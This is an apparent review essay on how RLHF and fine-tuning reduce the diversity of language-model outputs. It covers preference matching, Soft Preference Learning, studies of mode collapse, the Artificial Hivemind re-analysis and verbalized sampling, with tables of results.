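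No usable language model does that, because nearly all possible texts are gibberish. OPT-1.3B chooses each token from 50,272 options, so there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and the entropy term rewards the model for spreading probability over them. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is higher when the tokens a model generates are less probable. One sample from Llama-2-7B repeated the word "thank" over and over.

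Their practical version, conditional preference matching, applies the entropy term only where the reference probability is above a threshold (they tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5) and keeps a KL-style penalty elsewhere. Whole answers almost never have probabilities that high, so the software presumably applied the threshold to each token. That takes the method further from the theorem, which is about whole responses.

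To test it, they measured the KL divergence between the language model's and the reward model's relative preferences over pairs of responses. The table gives the results behind their main improvements of 29% and 41%.

| Model and training | Divergence from the reward model | Entropy | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary RLHF | 2.23 | 1.05 | 4.82 | 108 |
| Llama-2-7B, conditional matching | 1.57 | 0.79 | 5.64 | 254 |
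| OPT-1.3B, ordinary RLHF | 1.16 | 1.85 | 6.81 | 110 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional matching | 0.68 | 1.71 | 7.08 | 229 |

Conditional matching does improve on this measure, but the remaining divergence is large. A model that was always certain would have a divergence of only 0.69 from a reward model that was always undecided. Conditional matching was designed to protect minority preferences, but it produced less varied text than ordinary RLHF, with lower entropy in all 18 comparisons that Xiao and colleagues report. They acknowledge that the threshold may reduce diversity. No experiment checked whether minority views appeared more often.

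### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues start from the fact that the KL penalty combines two terms:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the model's entropy. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y) over the new model's answers, which is high when the model writes things that the reference model finds improbable. Ordinary RLHF gives both terms the weight β, so a developer who wants more variety also has to accept a stronger pull towards the reference model. Soft Preference Learning gives them separate weights and maximises

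expected reward + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

For two answers, the odds at the optimum are

(odds in the reference model)^(β/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, an answer preferred by 60% of raters makes up 60% of responses if the reference model is neutral, 63% if the reference model gives it 80% of the time, and 57% if it gives it 20% of the time. Even if the reference model gives that answer only 1% of the time, its share rises to 49%. Removing the cross-entropy term would give preference matching, including the gibberish that method produces.

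Slocum and colleagues apply the change to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model and has the same optimum as RLHF. They call the ratio α/β a global temperature, which flattens the probabilities of whole texts but keeps the most probable text the most probable. Ordinary temperature instead flattens the probabilities of each next token, which can turn a good text into nonsense as unlikely tokens accumulate.

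In their main test, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on a public set of human comparisons and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 new prompts. They measured diversity by embedding distance and by a language model's ratings of how much the responses disagreed and how much their content varied. They measured quality by success on a chatbot benchmark, the score from a separate reward model, and cross-entropy. For all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature scaling. For six of the nine, it also beat DPO with sampling rules that discard improbable tokens. Quality still fell as diversity rose, but the responses did not become mostly nonsense even at a global temperature of 11.

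To measure the range of societal perspectives, they generated 32 responses to each of the 60 statements in the Political Compass test, an online political quiz. A language model scored each response from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and they calculated how widely the scores for each statement varied. The scores varied more at a global temperature of 2 than with plain DPO. DPO at an ordinary temperature of 1.4 produced about as much variation, but its text was much less coherent.

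This is weak evidence about views. The scale has no midpoint, so a DPO response that carefully weighed class against nationality counted as disagreeing that class divides people more. A response at temperature 1.4 that broke down into fragments of code and several languages counted as strong agreement. Slocum and colleagues also did not compare the spread with any population's opinions.

A model is well calibrated if the answers it assigns 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, DPO made the model more overconfident, and raising the global temperature restored its earlier calibration and then improved on it. Accuracy stayed about the same. That does not mean an answer sampled from the model would be right as often, because flattening the probabilities need not change which option ranks first.

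Variety also helped on the hardest grade-school math problems when the model had many attempts. Soft Preference Learning at a global temperature of 1.1 found a correct answer within 128 attempts 58% of the time, compared with 49% for DPO. On problems of medium difficulty, DPO did better, with 85% compared with 81%.

These settings are far from proportional representation. With a global temperature of 2 and β at 0.1, α is 0.2, which turns a 60/40 split into 88/12 and an 80/20 split into 99.9/0.1, again assuming a neutral reference model. Slocum and colleagues found that performance was best somewhere between ordinary training and α = 1, so a developer who wanted exact proportions would have to accept lower performance.

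In *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) reran the method on four models as a baseline for their own. They measured diversity as an average of scores for wording, meaning and syntax, and quality as a GPT-4o rating out of 10.

| Starting model | Diversity: start | Diversity: RLHF | Diversity: Soft Preference Learning | Quality: start | Quality: RLHF | Quality: Soft Preference Learning |
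|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.3 | 40.4 | 42.7 | 6.00 | 6.30 | 6.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.3 | 41.8 | 43.6 | 5.32 | 5.68 | 5.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 37.0 | 40.8 | 7.78 | 7.90 | 7.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 38.0 | 37.2 | 7.67 | 7.80 | 6.71 |

The method worked well on both Qwen models, but on Llama-3.1-8B it reduced both diversity and quality. Pan and colleagues attribute the drop to separating the two terms, which they think makes training sensitive to the starting model. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival method carefully, so better settings might have avoided some of the drop.

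Their own method maximises entropy while requiring the average reward to stay at least as high as RLHF's. It produced more varied text than RLHF on all four models. But with their settings, the method's optimum raises the raters' odds to the 250th power, compared with the 100th for RLHF's optimum. Training for a single pass over the data probably left the models far from either optimum. Even so, a higher diversity score may not mean that minority preferences survived.

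### What pooled comparisons leave out

Preference matching and Soft Preference Learning change the objective itself, so they need neither an archive nor a list of the kinds of answer made in advance. But like MARA, they balance whole texts rather than views. Suppose raters prefer any text favoring broad expansion over any text favoring exemptions by 60 to 40, and there are three times as many acceptable texts favoring exemptions. Exact preference matching would then produce answers favoring exemptions two thirds of the time, even though most raters prefer broad expansion.

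The number of wordings of the same answer can also distort the rewards. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of work that treats reward learning as a kind of voting, Bradley–Terry training behaves like the Borda rule, which gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. An answer's reward therefore depends on what raters compared it with. If the sample contains ten rewordings of current access, answers that do well against current access get higher rewards.

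A Borda winner can be the first choice of few people. Suppose 45% of raters rank broad expansion first, exemptions second and current access third, 40% have the reverse order, and 15% rank exemptions first, broad expansion second and current access third. Exemptions win 55% of comparisons with broad expansion and 60% with current access, so they get the highest reward. A language model that exactly matched the fitted Bradley–Terry model would favour exemptions in about 40% of answers, broad expansion in 35% and current access in 25%, compared with first-choice shares of 15%, 45% and 40% among raters.

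A better formula cannot recover those shares from the comparisons, because different populations can produce identical data, as Kim and colleagues point out. Suppose half the residents of one town rank broad expansion first, exemptions second and current access third, and the other half reverse that order. In a second town, half rank exemptions first, broad expansion second and current access third, and the other half reverse that order. Every comparison in both towns splits 50/50, but exemptions are the first choice of nobody in the first town and half the residents of the second. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate every set of first-choice shares that fits the comparisons, and they guarantee each favourite at least some fraction of its true share.

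Pooled data also do not show why raters disagree. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the training loss to a hidden ballot box, but the votes counted here include both considered judgments and mistakes. A 60/40 split could come from two groups with settled and opposing views, or from raters who all find the answers about equally good. Slocum and colleagues put disagreement among the raters of their main dataset at 37% and note that much of it may be random noise. If so, favouring the majority corrects errors that matching the proportions would preserve.

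The case for matching is weaker still for factual questions. If 30% of raters share a misconception, a model that matches the raters' views repeats it in 30% of its answers, while ordinary RLHF with a neutral reference model and β at 0.1 would repeat it in about 0.02%. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer. Their regulariser does not distinguish those prompts, so a developer would have to sort them first. That is difficult because people disagree about which questions are matters of opinion.

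## Measuring diversity before and after RLHF: the study by Kirk and colleagues and its reinterpretation

The tilting formula describes where training would end if it reached the optimum. Real training stops earlier, so the variety a model actually loses has to be measured. In a study that first appeared in 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's answers to the same prompt much more alike than supervised fine-tuning did. In 2024, another group argued that most of the variety models lose in training was not worth keeping. Later evidence supports part of that argument, but some of the lost variety seems to have been useful.

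### The reports of 2022

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous Conjecture researcher janus, gave well-known early examples. It compared OpenAI's davinci, which only continues text, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When the prompt was "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, that there is no one answer to this question, often with more than 99% of the probability on a single next token.

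janus also asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The davinci model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. With other wordings, the tuned model's top number usually had a probability between 10% and 70%, compared with about 1% for an even spread. A prompt that imitated a Python session did get a fairly flat spread from it, so the tuning had not removed that ability altogether.

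Sampling at a higher temperature didn't help. At 1.4 the replies about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they followed the usual template until an improbable word turned them into nonsense. janus also rewrote a reply partway through and let the model continue, and after one such edit the last sentence was word for word the same as before.

The original title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* attributed the problem to RLHF. janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and added a correction. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from janus's company, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. The post's main examples are therefore evidence about a kind of supervised fine-tuning. The post also includes an example of RLHF, a summarisation model that OpenAI had trained too hard against its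 reward model. Its summaries followed one template, including misspellings such as "postponees".

The follow-up repeated the number test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found no collapse onto 97. Commenters were not convinced. One argued that next-token probabilities can look varied even when whole texts are not, and gave the example of a model whose stories all ended in a wedding party. Others pointed out that davinci was the wrong baseline, because OpenAI had built both tuned models from code-davinci-002. The dispute was hard to settle with a few prompts and models whose training OpenAI had mostly not disclosed.

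### Three measures of variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used models whose training was known. The main models all started from the base model LLaMA 7B. For summarisation, the researchers fine-tuned it on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons. They then ran RLHF with β at 0.05, using the fine-tuned model as the reference model. They also tried best-of-16 sampling from the fine-tuned model. For instruction following, they used models that an earlier project, AlpacaFarm, had trained in a very similar way.

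To measure diversity, they drew 16 outputs at temperature 1 for each of 500 inputs and applied three measures.

The first measure counts distinct n-grams, which are runs of n tokens, for n from 1 to 5. Slides from a talk by Kirk and colleagues illustrate low diversity with openings such as "Please help with", "Please help me" and "Please assist me". Only five of the nine words in these three openings are distinct, as are five of the six pairs of neighbouring words. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so the measure corrects for length.

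The second measure is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the outputs' Sentence-BERT embeddings.

The third measure uses a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions between outputs raise the score and entailments lower it. Of the three, only this one measures disagreement, so it can distinguish two sentences that differ only by the word "not". Sixteen essays that all recommend exemptions in different words could score high on the first measure and low on the third.

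Kirk and colleagues calculated each measure in two ways. Per-input diversity compares the 16 outputs for one prompt and then averages over prompts. Cross-input diversity pools one output from each of the 500 prompts, so it is low when a model writes similarly whatever the prompt.

### What RLHF did to the summaries

Per-input diversity was much lower after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning, whether measured by n-grams or by embeddings. The contradiction measure showed no meaningful difference. Cross-input diversity also fell on the n-gram and embedding measures, but by much less. A second family of models, OPT, showed the same trends at sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

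On the first two measures, best-of-16 had cross-input diversity similar to or higher than the fine-tuned model's. Selecting with a reward model therefore did not by itself make summaries of different posts alike, and something about the reinforcement learning must have contributed. The comparison leaves out per-input diversity for best-of-16, where one would expect selection to narrow the outputs.

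RLHF did improve the summaries. GPT-4 compared each one with a reference summary, and RLHF won more often than supervised fine-tuning, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were not in the training data. Best-of-16 won more often still. Win rates for all three methods fell by about the same amount from Reddit to news, so RLHF generalized no better than the others on this task. It did generalize better on instruction following, where its lead grew on a test set of multi-step instructions unlike the training prompts.

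These win rates depend on GPT-4's judgment. On 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the reference summaries 24% of the time and the supervised fine-tuned model's 8% of the time, while human labellers preferred each model's summaries 30% of the time. Twenty-five articles are too few for a firm conclusion, but on larger sets of existing comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

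Kirk and colleagues also varied β from 0.01 to 1, expecting that a stronger penalty might restore some variety, but raising β lowered both per-input diversity and quality. Under the tilting formula, diversity should have risen, because a larger β moves the optimum back towards the more varied fine-tuned model. The runs with strong penalties were presumably far from that optimum. Kirk and colleagues do not explain the result, and a developer who raises β to protect diversity should check that it has that effect.

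The diversity results come from summarisation alone. In initial experiments on instruction following, the researchers saw no meaningful differences. They suspect that their measures suit short outputs and that the greater length of RLHF answers distorts the results. Another possible reason is that AlpacaFarm's supervised model was trained on answers written by text-davinci-003, an RLHF-trained model, and may have picked up that model's low diversity without any reinforcement learning of its own.

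Summarisation is also an odd task for testing whether a model has lost views. Sixteen good summaries of one Reddit post should agree about what the post says, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that diversity matters less in summarisation than in a chatbot. The unchanged contradiction score is mildly reassuring, but a model has little occasion to express a view in a summary.

### Were the lost answers worth keeping?

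In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) chose questions that invite different views. They used 434 short questions on controversial topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and 50 open-ended requests, such as naming the greatest woman in history. They compared the base model Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 Chat, the version its developer trained with human feedback. They also gave the base model a prompt with instructions and three example conversations, which makes it behave more like an assistant without further training.

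Each model answered every question five times. Lake and colleagues compared pairs of answers using Jaccard similarity, the number of word stems the two share divided by the number of distinct stems across both. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Controversial: helpfulness | Similarity | Words | Open-ended: helpfulness | Similarity | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 37 | 3.08 | 0.11 | 149 |
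| Llama 2 base with examples | 4.00 | 0.23 | 203 | 4.34 | 0.24 | 261 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 412 | 4.94 | 0.34 | 552 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.37 | 0.45 | 98 | 4.90 | 0.36 | 355 |

The chat model's answers were two to three times as similar to one another as the base model's, which confirms the usual finding. To find out what had been lost, Lake and colleagues compared each chat answer with five base answers to the same question and had GPT-4 judge how much of each base answer the chat answer covered. Base answers with a lot of uncovered content tended to be unhelpful. One, for example, was a block of JSON, a data format for software. The content of helpful base answers was mostly also in the chat model's single long answer.

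GPT-4 also sorted the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers were yes or no. Most of the chat model's answers presented both sides, and they were much more consistent across samples. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism, which Sorensen and colleagues had suggested RLHF might cause.

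They also tried to get chat-like answers from the base model by prompting alone. When the prompt included a summary of the chat model's answer, the closest of five base answers was nearly as similar to that answer as two chat answers were to each other (0.33 against 0.34 on the open-ended questions, and 0.31 against 0.36 on the controversial ones). The chat training seems to have made certain answers far more likely without adding much that the base model couldn't already write. However, including a summary of the target answer in the prompt makes this test fairly easy.

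The explanation works well for the controversial questions, but their own table suggests that it is incomplete. On those questions, the example conversations alone gave the base model about 70% of the chat model's gain in helpfulness but only about a third of its rise in similarity. The other two-thirds or so of the rise therefore came with a fairly small improvement in helpfulness. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the same questions were the most alike, though they averaged 98 words, so the effect does not depend on long answers that combine many points.

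The check for missing content has limits too. Five samples at a temperature of 0.5 will mostly show the base model's common answers and could easily miss a rare but valuable view. GPT-4 is itself a tuned chat model and may rate an unfamiliar kind of answer as unhelpful. The "both" label is also little evidence that presenting two sides was sensible. The reply that there is no one answer to whether bugs are real would probably get this label, although Overton pluralism covers only reasonable views.

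Lake and colleagues' account applies best to comparisons with an untuned base model, whose off-topic text and stray code count as variety. It explains much less of what Kirk and colleagues found, because their baseline had already learned to write summaries and a short summary of one post has no room for several views. RLHF probably removed some poor summaries, since the ones it produced won more often, but neither study measured how much of the loss of diversity this accounts for. The cross-input result also remains unexplained, because Lake and colleagues only compared answers to the same question. Some requests cannot gain from a longer answer. Someone who wants a random number or a short story needs one at a time, so the variety has to come from repeated samples.

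### Which stage of training removes variety

Kirk and colleagues measured how much diversity RLHF removed from models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the loss from supervised fine-tuning itself. They fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a common set of instructions with one answer each, and measured overlap with Self-BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when responses to the same prompt share more words and phrases. A language model rated quality out of 5. The table gives the results on short instructions.

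| Model | Overlap before | Overlap after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 12.7 | 44.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 13.9 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 8.4 | 35.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 12.2 | 44.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 31.5 | 44.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 17.6 | 46.6 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

Overlap also roughly doubled for five of the six models when they continued short stories. The exception was Qwen-3, which had been through other training before the experiment and kept producing step-by-step reasoning instead of telling the story.

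Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the lost variety to the model ignoring rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining. Their alternative training loss, TOFU, gives more weight to tokens that the model still finds improbable and sooner reduces the weight of those it already predicts well. With TOFU, overlap on the short instructions was between 16 and 24, about half the level after ordinary fine-tuning, and quality was at most 0.3 lower. This suggests that the lost variety was not mostly poor responses. TOFU also did best on NoveltyBench, which counts responses that differ in meaning, so the added variety was not just different wordings of the same answer.

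The same pattern appeared in mathematics. When Qwen-2.5-Math-7B made repeated attempts at a set of grade-school problems, it solved 88.0% of them at least once after TOFU training, compared with 81.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The extra variety helped someone who could check many attempts, but the average attempt was correct less often (46.8% compared with 60.1%), which hurt someone who would see only one.

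No single training stage seems to cause the loss of diversity in every model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), found that some model families lost most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. It is therefore often misleading to call the difference in diversity between a base model and a finished chat model "diversity loss from RLHF".

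That gap is still large. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew ten responses to each of a set of open-ended prompts from real chatbot users. The base version of Llama-3-8B gave an average of 8.13 responses that differed in meaning, and the finished Instruct version gave 2.58. A separate reward model gave the base responses an average score of 1.28 and the Instruct responses 7.62. The researchers call this nearly six times the quality, but the zero point on a reward model's scale is usually arbitrary, so only the difference between the scores means much. Lake and colleagues' objection also applies, since ten irrelevant responses can count as ten different meanings.

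Wang and colleagues then tested whether any of that variety was usable. Their system, BACo, switches between the two models while generating text. In one version, the finished model supplies function words such as "and" or "if". Elsewhere, the base model takes over when the probability of its most likely next token falls below a chosen threshold, which suggests that several continuations are plausible. With the best switching rule, BACo improved a combined measure of diversity and quality by 21.3% over the strongest other training-free methods, and human evaluations supported the result. If none of the base model's extra variety had been usable, mixing it in should have lowered quality about as much as raising the temperature does.

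### Models that are too varied

All these comparisons take an earlier version of the model as the standard, yet a base model has no special claim to the right amount of variety. Skobelev and colleagues compare models with people instead. They use the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

C = Σ p(y)²

Dividing the model's C by the human C gives a collision ratio, which is above 1 when the model is too uniform and below 1 when it is too varied. If residents split 50/30/20 on car-free streets, C is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A model that recommends exemptions 97% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two answers has a C of 0.94 and a ratio of about 2.5. A model that gives each answer a third of the time has a ratio of 0.88, which makes it slightly too varied.

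The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys, with prompts that described a demographic group and asked for one answer. For three of the models, the median ratio of human to model effective choice was between 1.6 and 2.9, so the models offered roughly one third to two thirds of the effective choice found among people. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level. The researchers also compared the structure of the models' solutions to programming problems with that of accepted human solutions. The two Gemma models were too uniform, and the two Qwen models were too varied.

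Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, every model's median was within 10% of the human level on every survey. Smaller amounts could make things worse: Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before it recovered. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that

|C(model) − C(people)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

so if the divergence is 0.01, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning on a representative sample of answers tries to reduce exactly this divergence. Optimising a reward does not.

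This seems to conflict with Klypa and Cherednichenko's finding that supervised fine-tuning makes models more uniform. The difference most likely comes from the data. The surveys contain many people's answers to the same question, so a model that copies them well has to reproduce their spread. Alpaca has only one answer per instruction, so a model can copy it well without keeping any others.

A model can have a collision ratio of 1 even when the mix of views in its answers differs from the population's. If residents split 50/30/20 among expansion, exemptions and current access, a model whose answers split 20/30/50 has the same collision probability, and so a ratio of 1, although it gives the residents' least popular view most often.

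## Do different models give the same answers? The Artificial Hivemind study and its re-analysis

Models from different companies tend to give similar answers to open-ended prompts, but the best-known study of this probably overstates the similarity because it compares the answers with a very low baseline. The similarity matters to anyone who switches chatbots hoping to find other views. If every chatbot recommended exemptions for car-free streets, trying a second or third one would not help.

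### The Artificial Hivemind study

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Infinity-Chat from prompts that users had sent to GPT-4 models. They used GPT-4o to sort the prompts and kept 26,070 that allow many good answers. More than half ask for creative writing, such as a joke about electric vehicles, and about 15% ask for ideas. For the main tests, they used 100 of these prompts. Three people checked each one, and a majority judged 89 to be open-ended. But in 19% of the individual judgments, the person thought the prompt had fewer than three reasonable answers, so some repetition would be natural.

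The Artificial Hivemind study drew 50 responses to each prompt from each of more than 70 models and compared the responses by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8. Between two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o even used the same phrase, "Elevate your iPhone with our", in a product description, and two models from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

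Jiang and colleagues' main example is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". They report that 1,250 responses from 25 models formed just two clusters, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, which discards tokens whose probability falls below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With this method, 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers need to preserve diversity during training, partly because users should not have to choose a sampling method.

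The study also compared reward model scores with human ratings of 750 responses, each rated by 25 people. The scores agreed less well with the average human rating among responses of similar quality. Correlations usually weaken when the range of ratings narrows, which explains some of the drop. Still, a reward gap between answers that people like equally does harm, because reward tilting magnifies it.

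### One river and many rarer images

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues checked what the metaphors compare time to. They collected 750 new responses to "Write a metaphor about time", 50 from each of 15 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and had Claude Fable 5 label the images in each response. A river appears in 80.5% of the responses, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Another 23 images appear in fewer than seven responses each. The shares add up to more than 100% because some responses contain several images.

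Jiang and colleagues also shared the original responses of 43 of their models. The river accounts for 90.2% of those responses and weaving for only 3.3%. The description of two clusters is therefore wrong, but the responses still show little variety, since a single image dominates.

The impression of two clusters came from a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, such a plot captures only 25% to 41% of the variation. Time was also a favourable example because, of the twelve topics they tried, including love, food and the Internet, it drew the most similar responses from each model.

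Schaeffer and colleagues think the rarer images matter in practice because, if models already produce them sometimes, a different prompt might bring them out more often without retraining. Their own data weaken this argument a little. In 132 of the 750 responses, the model offered several metaphors to choose from, and 26 of the 37 images appear only in those responses. Among the 617 responses that settled on one metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

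### Why a similarity score needs a comparison group

A similarity of 0.8 means little by itself, because two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and much of their vocabulary, all of which raise the score even when the ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues' baseline compared responses to different prompts, which could pair a blurb for an invented religion with an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Against that baseline, answers to the same prompt from any two people who kept to the topic would also look unusually similar.

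Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the original study's responses by comparing answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To identify the ideas, they had Claude Fable 5 label the core idea of 100 responses to each of 15 prompts, and they used a clustering algorithm to group the embeddings of responses to 50 prompts.

| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
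|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.703 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.723 | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs, with min-p sampling | not given | 61.2% |

So even if every response expressed a different idea, between a fifth and a third of the pairs would probably pass the threshold. The observed share is two to three times as high, so some convergence remains. Comparing it with the new baseline may understate that convergence, because the baseline pairs also come from language models. If the models share a style that makes different ideas sound alike, that style raises the baseline too.

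The same problem affects another of Jiang and colleagues' measures. They pooled the responses of 25 models to each prompt, picked out the 50 most alike, and found that these came from about eight models on average. They read this as strong convergence, because completely distinct models would give a count of one. But if it made no difference which model wrote a response, the count would be about 22. Eight is closer to one than to 22, and nobody has measured what the count would be for 25 varied writers.

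A matched set of human answers would help with all of this. Researchers would give many people the same prompts and length instructions as the models, and measure their answers in the same way. The river has been an image for time since at least Heraclitus. If 80% of people also chose it, the models would be reproducing a human habit, but if 30% did, the models would be narrowing what people write. Human answers would also supply the human half of the collision ratio that Skobelev and colleagues use. Fifty samples from one model should be compared with answers from 50 people, rather than 50 answers from one person, because a single chatbot answers many users.

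Such a set is hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use the pilot as a baseline.

The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the models heavily favour one image. With newer models and different prompts, they found an average similarity of 0.805 among one model's responses, in line with the original result. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify, that embeddings may miss some creative variation, and that they have not established why the responses converge. The groups mainly disagree about how much of the similarity counts as collapse and whether the remedy has to come from training. Neither group tested whether models take the same side on disputed questions,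 and embedding similarity would be a poor way to test this.

### Changing the prompt or the sampling

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the failure of one sampling method, min-p, does not show that training has to change. Min-p was also a poor choice for the test, because the human ratings its inventors collected show no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 14 models, reports a similar weakness in other sampling settings. It mentions that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. In the study's tests, a few tokens get most of the probability, and the other good tokens are scattered among bad ones far down the ranking. Raising the temperature therefore makes nonsense more likely along with the rarer good answers. Any rule that keeps only the top-ranked tokens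 must either drop good ones or admit bad ones. The losses multiply over a text. If a rule keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of the good texts remain reachable.

A new prompt changes the probabilities themselves, so the old ranking can change too. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five alternative wordings on their 12 topics and 15 models. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they asked it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else.

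All five wordings increased the spread of the embeddings. The poet prompt raised effective rank the most. Effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions the responses vary along, rose from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all the models' pooled responses.

The effect on ideas was less clear. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a language model could classify. The effective number of ideas, which counts common ideas more heavily than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, and chance could explain that difference. The share of unclassified responses also roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. These may have been original or just obscure, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure quality. Still, their results show that a simple change of wording can raise measured diversity,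 which undermines the claim that only training can raise it.

### Typicality bias and verbalized sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer both an explanation for mode collapse and a prompt that reduces it. The explanation is typicality bias, a tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like things more when they have seen them before or can process them easily. Zhang and colleagues model the effect by adding a term to the reward:

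R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + noise

R_true is the answer's real usefulness, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the tilting formula gives an optimum proportional to

π_ref(y)^γ · exp(R_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The optimum therefore raises the reference proportions of equally useful answers to the power γ instead of preserving them. Suppose the three positions on car-free streets are equally useful and the reference model splits 50/30/20. If α were 0.57 and β were 0.1, γ would be 6.7 and the optimum would split about 96.6/3.2/0.2. More preference data would not remove the problem because, as Skobelev and colleagues note, even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the raters' bias.

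Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. Both responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The response that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. These estimates come from average probabilities per token, so the example above, which puts them into the formula for whole texts, is only illustrative.

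There is good evidence for some preference of this kind, but calling all of it bias goes too far. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more probable and more helpful. Preference data also can't explain the whole loss of diversity. In Zhang and colleagues' own test on poems, a model's diversity score fell from 45.4% to 20.8% during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and then to 10.8%.

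Their remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for several responses and a probability for each. A typical prompt requests five short stories about a bear, sampled at random from the full range of possibilities. Users can ask for more unusual responses by requiring each stated probability to be below 0.10. The reasoning is that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but if asked for a distribution of jokes it gives the most typical distribution, which should be closer to the variety in the pretraining data.

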